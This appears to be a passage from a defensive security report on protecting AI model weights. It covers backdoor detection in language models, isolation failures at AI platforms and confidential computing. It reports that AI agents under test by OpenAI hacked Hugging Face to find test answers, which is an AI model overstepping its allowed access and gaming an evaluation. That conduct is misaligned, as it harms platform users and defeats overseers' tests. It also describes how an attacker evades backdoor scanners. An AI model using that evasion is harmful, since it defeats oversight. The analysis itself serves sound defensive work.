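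They do something similar for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, such as one that prices houses by adding a fixed amount for each square metre and another for each bedroom. An attacker may have arranged for one particular house to get a low price. To price that house without asking the model about it directly, the owner asks about pairs of random houses that lie on a straight line with it, extends the line to estimate the price, and takes the median of many such estimates. The attacker can't corrupt the prices of most random houses without spoiling the model's overall accuracy, which the owner can test.

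The 2024 paper counts a repair as successful if, whatever the attacker did, the repaired answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model the defender would have been happy to use. The guarantee makes no assumption about the suspect model beyond its measurable accuracy, and it holds even against undetectable backdoors.

The method assumes that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for good answers to support questions. The basic linear method also needs the suspect model to be very accurate already. With 100 input features, the model's error on most inputs must be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the method guarantees.

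An earlier, simpler defence averages the model's answers over many slightly blurred copies of an input. This works if the owner knows roughly how much the attacker changes each input, but an attacker who knows the amount of blurring can make a larger change to evade the defence.

### Scanners and the backdoors they catch

Practical scanners lack such guarantees, but they do work on language models. Microsoft announced one in February 2026 in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner lets the model generate text freely and searches that text for the trigger. This works even when the trigger and the bad behaviour are not known in advance.

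*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a backdoor scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the backdoors all produced a fixed output. The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of these models, but not all.

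This method may find little evidence of a backdoor that responds to meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, whatever the wording. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the model. The method compares the suspect model with the open model it came from and scores each token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. Because all fine-tuning changes some tokens' scores, the method then compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tunes. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested.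 The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with a few hundred million weights each. Khilar then attacked the method. In one attack, Khilar left the scanned layers untouched during the poisoning, then filled them with changes to disguise this. The method found the trigger in none of the 16 models. In the eight models disguised with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. So an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Few papers test scanners this hard, and other scanners might fail in the same way.

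Detection can also get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites work on a different weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Two other tools are relevant to owners who can't replace a suspect model. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejects prompts that cause sudden spikes in an adapter's internal signals. Its test set contains 75 adapters from a public collection, with five known kinds of attack, including one whose trigger has several parts that must appear in order. *BackFlush* (2026) detects a backdoor by trying to plant another one, which is easier in a model that already has one. It removes backdoors without knowing the trigger, and it cut the success rate of attacks that used typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns from 95–99% to below 1%.

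### Why the scanners and the theorem are both right

The theorem proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but the scanners can still detect certain others.

The two kinds of backdoor also get into a model differently. In the scanner tests, researchers trained models on poisoned examples until they learned to respond to a trigger. This training leaves traces, such as memorised text or unusual changes to the weights. The attacker in the theorem writes the mechanism into the weights directly, or chooses the random numbers that produce it. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference is fundamental. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, someone who has the weights can work out what it learned. A model can't learn to check secure signatures from examples, because the signatures are designed so that nobody can learn to forge them that way.

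An intruder with write access to stored weights could use either method. Poisoned fine-tuning needs only standard tools, so most attackers would probably choose it, and a scanner has a fair chance of detecting their backdoors. A skilled attacker with a valuable target could build a backdoor unlike any that current scanners have been tested on. Published detection rates are weak evidence about that case, because the researchers chose which backdoors to test.

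How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on why the model was scanned. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about 8% of alarms are correct. After a breach in which the intruder had write access, the owner might put the chance of a backdoor at 10%. An alarm would then be correct about 91% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 1.3%. The 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic. Tests of Microsoft's scanner produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

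## Isolation between systems: which assumptions are reasonable

The owner of a model needs to scan or replace it only if an intruder could have reached it. When a provider announces that someone broke into a test server or another customer's account, the owner must judge whether the intruder could have reached the model from there. That depends on whether the breached system and the one holding the model are isolated, meaning that someone with full control of one can do no more to the other than a stranger on the internet could.

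Access control and encryption don't provide this. Suppose a provider runs the support firm's adapter and another customer's model on the same machine. Access control makes the firm's endpoint refuse the other customer's requests, but it can't stop the other customer's program from reading the adapter in the machine's memory, because that takes no request. Encrypting the stored file doesn't help either, because the machine needs readable weights to run the model. Isolation has to keep the other program out of that memory. (Keeping out the machine's operator as well takes special hardware.)

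Isolation can also work in only one direction. A backup system has to read production files, so an intruder in the backup system can read them too, but someone who breaks into production may have no way to access the backups.

| Boundary | What it should prevent |
| --- | --- |
| Between tenants | One customer reading or changing another's models, data or prompts |
| Between a job and its host | A training or serving program taking over the machine that runs it |
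| Between development and production | An intruder in a test system reaching customers' files |
| Between provider and customer accounts | A break-in at the provider opening the customer's own systems, or the reverse |
| Between a system and its logs or backups | An intruder erasing the evidence or the spare copies, or finding secrets in them |

### Jobs, hosts and other tenants

Most AI platforms run customers' programs in containers. The containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can see and do. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the container, can reach the host and usually the other containers from there. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel must still get through the software that separates virtual machines. Researchers have escaped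 from virtual machines too, but much less often.

AI platforms are harder to isolate than most because customers upload models, some of which contain code. In a 2024 test, researchers at Wiz uploaded a private model to Hugging Face with their own code in it. They then asked the platform to run the model, which gave them control of a container.

The researchers then crossed the boundary between tenants, mainly by collecting the host machine's credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine's programs can get its credentials. They could do this because the service answered requests from inside the container. Wiz reports that common configuration mistakes in Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers over a cluster of machines, then let them reach other customers' models, datasets and Spaces.

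In a second test, the researchers ran code through a Space's setup file and reached an internal registry of container images. Attackers could use an insecure registry to modify other people's models, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*. Wiz and Hugging Face worked on the fixes together. The Hacker News (2024) describes the main recommendation as a setting that stops containers from contacting the metadata service.

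Wiz found a different weakness at Replicate, a platform that runs models for other companies. A malicious model could interfere with a central queue that carried many customers' requests and answers. The Hacker News (2024) quotes Wiz's conclusion that this would have exposed every Replicate customer's prompts and results. Replicate fixed the flaw, and Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* states that no customer data was compromised. TechTarget reports that Wiz also found similar problems in SAP AI Core, an AI service from the business software company SAP.

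Containers that use Nvidia GPUs need the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges on the host while it connects a container to the GPU. In 2024 and 2025, Wiz disclosed flaws in the toolkit that let a malicious container take over the host. Nvidia fixed them, but so many AI platforms use the toolkit that each flaw affected competing providers at the same time.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes what a container escape could lead to at Replicate. On the host, Wiz's researchers found a password for the central request queue. This gave them another way to reach the queue after the flaw from the earlier test had been fixed. Ben Sasson lists the potential impact as access to prompts and answers for both public and private models.

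These tests prove that a skilled outsider could have crossed the boundary on the day of the test, but not that anyone else did. They are also poor evidence of how many platforms are vulnerable, because researchers choose their targets and seldom publish failed attempts. Still, the successes at three quite different companies suggest that the problem is common, and Wiz told TechRadar that it didn't consider the findings unique to Hugging Face.

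In at least one recent case, the boundary between tenants seems to have held. The intruders who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 launched their attack from a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, on the cloud platform Modal. A Modal customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. The intruders had administrator rights inside it, but Modal's technology chief told Bloomberg that the platform itself "wasn't compromised", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is mildly encouraging, but the claim comes from Modal, and the intruders were using the platform to reach Hugging Face, so they may never have tried to reach its other customers.

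### ModeLeak: one customer's models are not isolated from each other

Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models, runs each customer's jobs in separate projects that Google manages. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws that the company's researchers found in the platform, using their own test environment.

The first flaw was in custom training jobs. Each job ran under an identity that Google supplied, and by default this identity could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Anyone with permission to create a training job could put their own code in it and use the identity's much wider permissions, for example to export datasets that their own account couldn't open. The researchers also downloaded files from Google's internal software repositories, though they couldn't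 establish how much that exposed.

To demonstrate the second flaw, the researchers deployed a model that gave them remote control of its serving container. The identity they found there had read-only permissions. They used it to list the project's clusters, get credentials for them and download the software images of every deployed model, including other teams' models. They then found storage buckets holding the models themselves and the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

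Google's console didn't let customers export those language models (the researchers' screenshot shows the export button greyed out), but this restriction didn't isolate the adapter files. They were in a bucket that the serving identity could read, so anyone who controlled one model's container could copy them.

Palo Alto Networks sells a product for finding such problems, but its account is detailed and Google fixed both flaws. The researchers report no access to another customer's models, so isolation between customers appears to have worked. There was little isolation between models belonging to the same customer. If the support firm had deployed an untested model from a public library in the same project as its adapter, that model could have been used to steal the adapter.

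Palo Alto Networks recommends keeping development and test environments separate from production, and letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive models. Separate projects are useful even after the fix because they limit what another flaw of this kind would expose.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026), and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Their route was similar to the one Wiz had demonstrated two years earlier, except that it started with a dataset instead of a model.

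Hugging Face runs programs that process the datasets its users upload. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. A malicious dataset first made one of these programs return files from its container, including secrets. Another weakness then let the intruders run code in the container.

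| What the intruders used | What they gained | Boundary crossed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious datasets | Secrets from a processing program, then control of it | Between a user's upload and the platform |
| Control of that program | The machine underneath it, with cloud and cluster credentials | Between a job and its host |
| A stolen credential for a shared account | Administrator rights on several clusters | Between internal clusters |
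| Other credentials found on the way | The internal network, and write access to source code | Between production and development |

The third step widened the intrusion the most. The clusters looked separate, but a setup error had put a shared connector account in a group with full administrator rights. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one stolen credential for this account gave access to several clusters on the evening of 11 July.

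The intruders also collected credentials from the metadata service. Noze reports that Hugging Face blocked container access to this service across the whole cluster only after the intrusion, though Wiz had recommended such a block in 2024. The earlier fix may have covered only part of the platform, or later changes may have undone it. When a provider says it has fixed a reported flaw, customers have reason to ask whether the fix covers every cluster and whether anyone has tested it since.

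Despite this access, the intruders opened only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they altered customers' models, datasets or Spaces. This is weak evidence that its boundaries protected customers, because the intruders seem to have wanted little beyond data connected to the test, and a thief looking for private models would have used the administrator rights differently.

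An incident report contains only what investigators could detect. Hugging Face was fortunate that its staff recovered some of the intruders' own logs from the outside sandbox and could match them with the platform's records. According to noze, a simple search of the logs still found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the intruders had encoded their traffic. An investigator without those logs, or the time to decode them, might have published a much shorter list of stolen secrets in good faith.

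Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the report's statements "bounded findings" and points out that intruders may have had write access even if no unauthorised package was shipped. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had checked its published software and found it clean. The later timeline confirmed that the intruders had been able to write to source code, although reviewers found no unauthorised changes. Both statements can be true, but a customer who read only the first could easily have assumed that the intruders never had write access.

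Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Several monitoring tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody prioritized them enough or connected them in time. The company now aims to have serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### From development to production

Development systems are usually less secure than production because developers need freedom to install new tools and experiment. That is acceptable if an intruder can't get from development to production. At Fireworks AI, someone who entered development machines through a sub-provider reached customers' data. A similar failure at Chainstack is better documented.

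Chainstack runs blockchain servers for other companies. It doesn't host models, but it separates test systems from production much as an AI platform would. The Block reports that on 26 October 2026 an intruder found a test installation of Grafana, a program for displaying monitoring data, that was open to the internet and still had its default administrator password.

The intruder went through Grafana to reach an internal tool server that required no login and had administrator rights over the whole development cluster. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), the intruder later obtained machine identities that worked in parts of production, and entered production on 29 October. 24-ore's *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale* reports that on 31 October, the last day, the intruder read secrets in bulk,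 used a stolen network key to connect to the databases, and searched them. Chainstack discovered the intrusion that day and cut off access.

Chainstack found no sign that the intruder had exploited a software flaw, so installing every security update would not have prevented the breach. The boundary failed because credentials available from the test environment were valid in production. The company could have checked for this in advance by searching the development cluster for credentials that worked in production.

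The account database held names, email addresses and password hashes. Chainstack has no evidence that the intruder read the credentials for customers' nodes, but it treats them as exposed because the intruder reached the systems that store them. This is better than waiting for proof, because customers can replace a credential in minutes and an intruder may have copied it without leaving a record.

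Grafana Labs, the company that makes Grafana, had its own intrusion in May 2026, in which someone took source code. The company says the intruder did not get into customers' production systems. Mandiant, which was given access to the company's logs, found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in the software delivered to users. That finding is narrower than the claim about production systems, but it is still better evidence than the company's word alone because it comes from an outside firm. Such cases get less attention than the failures, so a list of famous breaches makes this boundary look weaker than it is.

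Development and production can't be completely separate, because new models have to get from one to the other, but it matters which side starts the transfer. If data scientists can upload only to a trial area, and a production program fetches finished files from there and checks their signatures, development machines need no credential that production accepts.

### The provider's account and the customer's

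A large cloud platform blocks requests from one customer's account to another unless a rule allows them. The thefts from Qubole's customers didn't break this separation, because the customers' own rules had given Qubole access. The more common weakness is that customers store passwords and keys with their provider, so someone who breaks into the provider can use them to get into systems elsewhere.

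Zeabur, which hosts applications for developers, lost its customers' keys this way on 27 August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, traces the intrusion across four boundaries:

1. The intruder exploited a flaw in a chat application that a customer was running on a cluster shared with others.
2. The cluster's internal network let the application connect to a cache of routing information. The cache also held old Zeabur API keys, one of which belonged to a team administrator.
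3. With that key, the intruder read the settings of an internal management program and found a key with unlimited rights over Zeabur's AWS account.
4. This gave the intruder control of the shared cluster, where a maintenance job had a private connection to the production database and a credential that could read more than the job needed.

The production database was with a different cloud company and had no entry point from the internet, but the maintenance job connected the two clouds, and whoever controlled the job could use its connection. The intruder read customers' environment variables, including database passwords and keys for AI services. A customer who asked about the database's security would probably have been reassured by the separate hosting and the lack of an internet entry point.

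The first confirmed database access came 5 hours and 20 minutes after the first unusual request, and bulk reading started about four hours later. Zeabur's monitoring detected none of this. The company learned of the intrusion the next day, when someone reported that a key was being abused. The intruder needed time to cross four boundaries, but a provider could have used that time to respond only if it had detected the intrusion.

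Zeabur had begun retiring both the shared clusters and the old type of key before the attack. In March it stopped customers from creating new projects on the clusters, but existing projects kept running with the old connections in place. A system due for removal needs the same protection as any other until someone turns it off, but staff often give it less attention because they expect it to disappear.

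Zeabur has since let customers with their own dedicated servers keep environment variables there instead of in its central database. In 2024, Hugging Face suspected that someone had read some of the secrets in its Spaces service. According to SC Media, it responded by putting those secrets under a key management service, which keeps encryption keys apart from the data they protect. That protects against a stolen database, but not against an intruder who obtains a credential with permission to decrypt, as happened at Railway. A customer gets more certainty by never storing the secret with the provider, or by giving the provider a key with very few permissions.

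### Logs and backups

Logs often contain secrets, and an intruder who can read them may not need to enter the system they describe. Surana's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* gives an example from Microsoft's platform. Data scientists can rent a cloud workstation there for training models and, as Microsoft recommends, put it on a private network. Microsoft installed a management program on each workstation that would send the workstation's service logs to any machine on the same network without requiring a credential.

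The logs recorded administrator commands that a data scientist typed into a terminal in the browser. If a command contained a password, an intruder on a neighbouring machine could read it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which dates from 2023. Surana notes that exploiting it would have left no entry in the customer's cloud logs, so customers could not tell whether anyone had done so. The private network kept strangers out but gave no protection against an intruder who controlled any machine inside it.

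An intruder with administrator rights can often switch off logging or delete old entries. A log is therefore reliable evidence only if the system sends entries promptly to a separate account, where the system's credentials can add entries but not remove them. The owner should also check how long the provider keeps log entries. Zeabur extended its log retention after the attack and filled gaps in its records of database, network and cache activity.

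A backup protects against an intruder with stolen credentials only if those credentials can't also delete the backup. In 2014 the code-hosting company Code Spaces shut down after an intruder who controlled its AWS account deleted most of its data and backups. One login controlled both. A model owner can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights in a separate account, ideally in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. The backup needs the same read restrictions as the original.

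### Hidden dependence

Many security plans assume that an intruder would have to break two systems separately. Suppose the support firm stores its adapter on one platform and the adapter's hash on another. To swap the adapter without the firm noticing, an intruder has to break into both. The following numbers are invented. If each platform has a 5% chance of a break-in during a year and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

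0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose the firm's staff use one login service for both platforms. The service has a 2% chance of a break-in, and a break-in there opens both. The chance that both platforms fail becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%.

This is nine times higher, although neither platform has become less secure. Cutting each platform's own risk from 5% to 1% would lower the total only to about 2.0%, as would adding a third platform behind the same login. Halving the risk at the login service would lower the total to about 1.2%.

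The shared account at Hugging Face was a real dependence of this kind, since its credential gave access to several clusters. AI gateways such as LiteLLM create another because they often store the keys for all of a company's model providers. Microsoft (2026) notes that a gateway may also hold database connection details and the rules that keep tenants apart. An intruder who takes over the gateway gets everything it holds, so a company that reaches four providers through one gateway doesn't have four independent systems.

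Some gateways have almost no protection. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet, and 294 accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). In Wiz's tests, using that key exposed the providers' keys and could give access to the gateway operator's cloud account. The share among all gateways is probably lower, because the sample leaves out those on closed networks, which careful companies are more likely to use.

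An owner can find hidden dependence between two systems by listing what they share, such as the login service, administrators, gateway, software and sub-provider, and asking what an intruder who controlled each one could access. Shared software is the hardest to remove. Two competing clouds may both use Nvidia's toolkit, and a firm that needs Nvidia's processors has little choice about it. A shared login is easier to deal with, because the firm can keep a separate account for its backups and hashes, with a password and security device that staff use for nothing else.

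### Common assumptions

The judgements below assume an outside attacker who holds a stolen credential or controls one system. An owner whose model would interest a government should be stricter about which assumptions to accept.

| Assumption | Judgement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large cloud refuses requests from other accounts unless a rule allows them | Reasonable | The Qubole thefts used rules that customers had written. Failures of the cloud's own identity system, such as Microsoft's in 2023, are serious but rare |
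| Another customer's virtual machine on the same host can't read my model | Reasonable | An intruder must break a further layer beyond the kernel, which researchers have seldom managed |
| Another customer's container on the same host can't read my model | Reasonable if the provider updates quickly and keeps broad credentials away from containers and hosts | Wiz crossed this boundary at Hugging Face with the host's credentials, and Nvidia's flaws gave control of hosts |
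| A model or dataset that a user uploads can't harm the platform | Unreasonable | Wiz got in with a model, and the July 2026 intruders with datasets |
| Models in the same project are isolated from each other | Unreasonable | In ModeLeak, one malicious model could copy all the others |
| An intruder in development can't reach production | Reasonable if production accepts no credential that is available in development | Chainstack's intruder needed only working credentials |
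| Nobody can reach a database that has no entry point from the internet | Unreasonable | Intruders reached Zeabur's and Chainstack's databases through internal connections |
| A break-in at the provider can't open my other systems | Reasonable if the provider holds no working keys to them | Zeabur's intruder read keys and passwords that customers had stored there |
| Two providers won't fail together | Reasonable if they have no common login, gateway or sub-provider | One common service can outweigh all the other risks, and common software leaves some risk even then |
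| Logs will reveal a break-in | Reasonable if a separate account stores them and someone responds to alerts | Hugging Face's tools raised alerts that staff did not connect in time |
| Backups will survive a break-in | Reasonable if the main account can't delete them | Code Spaces lost most of its backups along with its data |
| A flaw that the provider has fixed won't return | Reasonable if someone retests it on every cluster | Intruders used Hugging Face's metadata service two years after Wiz's warning |
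| "No evidence of access" means that nobody had access | Unreasonable | Investigators can report only what their records let them detect |

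## Confidential computing: hiding the model from the machine's operator

Isolating customers from one another does not protect a model from the machine's operator, or from an intruder who steals an administrator's credential. Confidential computing uses the hardware to control access to a machine's memory, so administrator rights no longer give access to the memory where a model runs.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain that the processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's software never has, detects tampering with that memory, and can sign an attestation of the software it loaded. On current servers, a TEE usually holds a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

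A large language model's calculations run mostly on a graphics card, so the card needs protection as well as the processor. NVIDIA's recent data-centre cards have a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the card and encrypts the traffic between card and processor. On the B200, it also encrypts the traffic between cards.

### From encrypted file to running model

Chrapek and colleagues set out a procedure for running a private model this way. For the support firm's adapter, it would go roughly as follows:

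1. The firm encrypts the adapter on its own computer and uploads the encrypted file. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a program that releases keys only under set conditions.
2. The firm rents a confidential virtual machine from the provider and specifies the software to run on it.
3. As the machine starts, the processor hashes this software. The resulting hash is the measurement.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a public key belonging to the new machine. A certificate from the chip's maker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The graphics card signs a report of its own.
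5. The key service verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with one that the firm calculated in advance.
6. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the software inside the TEE can read it.
7. That software decrypts the adapter inside the TEE and loads it onto the card.

An operator who copies the stored file or the host's memory gets only encrypted data. The firm can also have the software report the adapter's hash, which would reveal a swapped model. End users can check the attestation too before they send prompts.

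### What the owner still trusts

This greatly shrinks the trusted computing base, but the chip makers stay in it. A design flaw or a leaked signing key at Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could make an attestation worthless.

The owner also relies on the measured code being correct. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. METR's researcher built an application with a flaw that disabled its login, and a TEE would have measured that application and signed the result despite the flaw. The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the software later opens a model file that contains code, that code runs inside the TEE and may be able to read everything there.

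The last dependency is the key service. Its key-release policy lists the program measurements for which the service releases the key, so whoever can edit the list decides which programs get the model.

### When the thief can change the rules

Suppose a thief steals the credential of the engineer who maintains the support firm's key-release policy. The thief writes a program that decrypts the adapter and saves it to an ordinary file, adds the program's measurement to the policy, and starts the program in a genuine TEE. The processor measures the program correctly, the signature is valid, and the key service finds a match and releases the key. The thief gets a readable copy of the adapter even though every part of the system worked as designed.

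A thief who can approve new code gets the same result without changing the policy. Many owners would find it tedious to add a measurement for every update, so they might accept any software their release system has signed. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the project's own release system signed the malicious version.

| Stolen credential | What it opens in an ordinary run | What it opens in a protected run |
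| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's administrator account on the host | Readable weights in memory | Encrypted memory, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Read access to the stored file | Usually readable weights | An encrypted file |
| Key for the endpoint | Use of the model | Use of the model |
| Control of approved software | Readable weights | Readable weights |
| Control of the key-release policy | Nothing, as there is no such policy | Readable weights |

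The owner still benefits, because it can count the credentials in the last two rows. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of someone stealing at least one of 200 credentials was about 18%. If only four people can change the policy or the approved code, the same calculation gives 0.4%. Those four become much more attractive targets, though, so the chance of someone stealing a credential from them would probably rise.

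Separation of duties would stop a thief with a single stolen credential by requiring a second person to use a separate device to approve every new measurement. The second person needs to build the program independently from its source code and compare the hashes, because nobody can tell what a program does from its hash alone. Changes to the list of approvers need the same second approval, or a thief could add an accomplice.

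The key service should also sit outside the cloud account that runs the model. Otherwise, an administrator of that account may be able to rewrite the policy, and the model's protection would again depend on one login. Notifying all the approvers and waiting a day before a new measurement takes effect would give them a chance to stop a thief who holds two credentials, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

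On a managed platform, the provider writes the serving software and may update it weekly. The model's owner can inspect each release, though few small firms have the staff to do so, or accept any release the provider signs. If the owner relies on the signature, someone who steals a credential for the provider's release system can again gain access to the model.

### Citadel, an early design for shared training

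In *Citadel*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) considered hospitals or banks that want to train a model with a technology firm on a cloud that none of them trusts. In the simplest design they discuss, everyone first agrees on the training program. Each party then encrypts its own data or model and releases the key only after checking the attestation itself. A side effect is that duties are separated, since a thief who controls one hospital's key gets only that hospital's data.

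The drawback is that the technology firm must show its training program to everyone. Citadel avoids this by splitting the program in two. The first part, which the data owners can read, runs in a separate TEE for each owner and calculates how that owner's data would change the model. The second part, which the firm keeps private, runs in another TEE and combines these updates. Random numbers hide each data owner's update and cancel out in the total.

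Citadel used Intel's SGX, and at the time the most expensive SGX machine on Microsoft's cloud had only 168 megabytes of protected memory. Citadel avoided this limit by splitting the work over many TEEs, and training took less than 1.73 times as long as it otherwise would have. But it relies on one central service for attestation and key distribution, so a thief who controlled that service could undo the separation. The design also does not address attacks that infer secrets from memory traffic or timing.

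### What it costs in speed

Newer hardware has enough protected memory for large models. Asad and Grunseid ran several on a server with eight B200 cards, with and without the protection. When serving a model, the protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. It reduced training throughput on eight cards by 10–13%, because the cards constantly exchange encrypted data.

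The calculations ran at nearly full speed. The main delay on a single card came from the processor's commands to it, which each took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In one test, the machine needed 4.51 milliseconds to produce the next token for each of eight requests. It sent about 185 commands in that time, so encryption should have added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds), close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. Software that sends the commands in batches avoids most of this delay.

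Protection also slows the loading of a model. At the reported 3.5 gigabytes per second for protected transfers, a 140-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to reach the card, compared with less than three seconds without protection. This delay matters mainly to services that often start new machines.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and have a reason to prefer low figures. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla, found a higher overhead in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), using a Google Cloud machine with one H100 card. Two open models produced 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second with protection on, so a firm would need about 18–21% more machines to serve the same traffic. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first token.

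Earlier, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a loss of only 4–8% on the H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They found the loss shrinks as the machine handles more requests at once and longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. A customer who rents a machine and uses ordinary settings should probably plan for a loss close to Mozilla's result, because the 1–3% figure is better evidence of what a specialist can achieve.

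### Who uses it

The technology is commercially available. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA shipped the H100's confidential mode in 2023, and by 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI. In May 2025, Google announced confidential H100 machines for clusters.

Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. The TEEs protect users' messages more than Meta's model weights. OpenAI called in 2024 for graphics cards that would receive readable weights only after attestation, and Anthropic published a design for confidential serving in 2025. Neither publication showed that the company's main models already ran this way.

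### Attacks on the hardware

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 broke these protections with cheap equipment. All three require someone to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Keys that sign SGX attestations |
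| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, for a limited time | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential machine |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | Forged Intel attestations, and the readable memory of another customer's protected machine |

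The costs come from the researchers, from KU Leuven (whose staff worked on Battering RAM) and from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). The 2025 attacks all work because server processors, to handle large memories quickly, encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without the key, or get the processor to accept old values.

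A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single leaked secret, because an attacker can use it to sign false reports for any program. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a stolen key to pass NVIDIA's attestation while their program ran with no protection.

The chipmakers consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel said it would not add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of security flaws, though it recommended a stronger memory-checking mode, available on some newer chips, against Battering RAM. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also took this view and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

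The encryption is built into the processor, so new software can't repair it. Intel's stronger mode also only partly protects against DDRop. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could still make a malicious machine pass attestation as a trusted one. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

### Could a remote thief use these attacks?

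A thief who has only a stolen credential can't install a circuit board in the provider's data centre. With DDRop, an accomplice could install the board in one visit and the thief could do the rest remotely, but few criminals would go to that trouble to steal a support firm's adapter.

The thief could instead attack a server of their own, avoiding the guards at the provider's data centre. If the firm's key service accepts approved software on any genuine Intel chip, the thief can download the encrypted adapter with a stolen storage credential, run the approved software at home and request the key. Because the attestation is valid, the key service releases the key, and the thief can then read the adapter from memory with an interposer.

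To prevent this, the key service has to check which machine is requesting the key as well as what it is running. In Sakurai's system, the organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each chip's unique number, and the key service accepts only chips that have one. The check takes a few milliseconds. Intel and AMD offer similar schemes for their own chips. All of these schemes add another credential to guard, because a thief who can sign certificates can get their own server accepted.

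Checking the machine may also help prevent attackers from diverting connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing.

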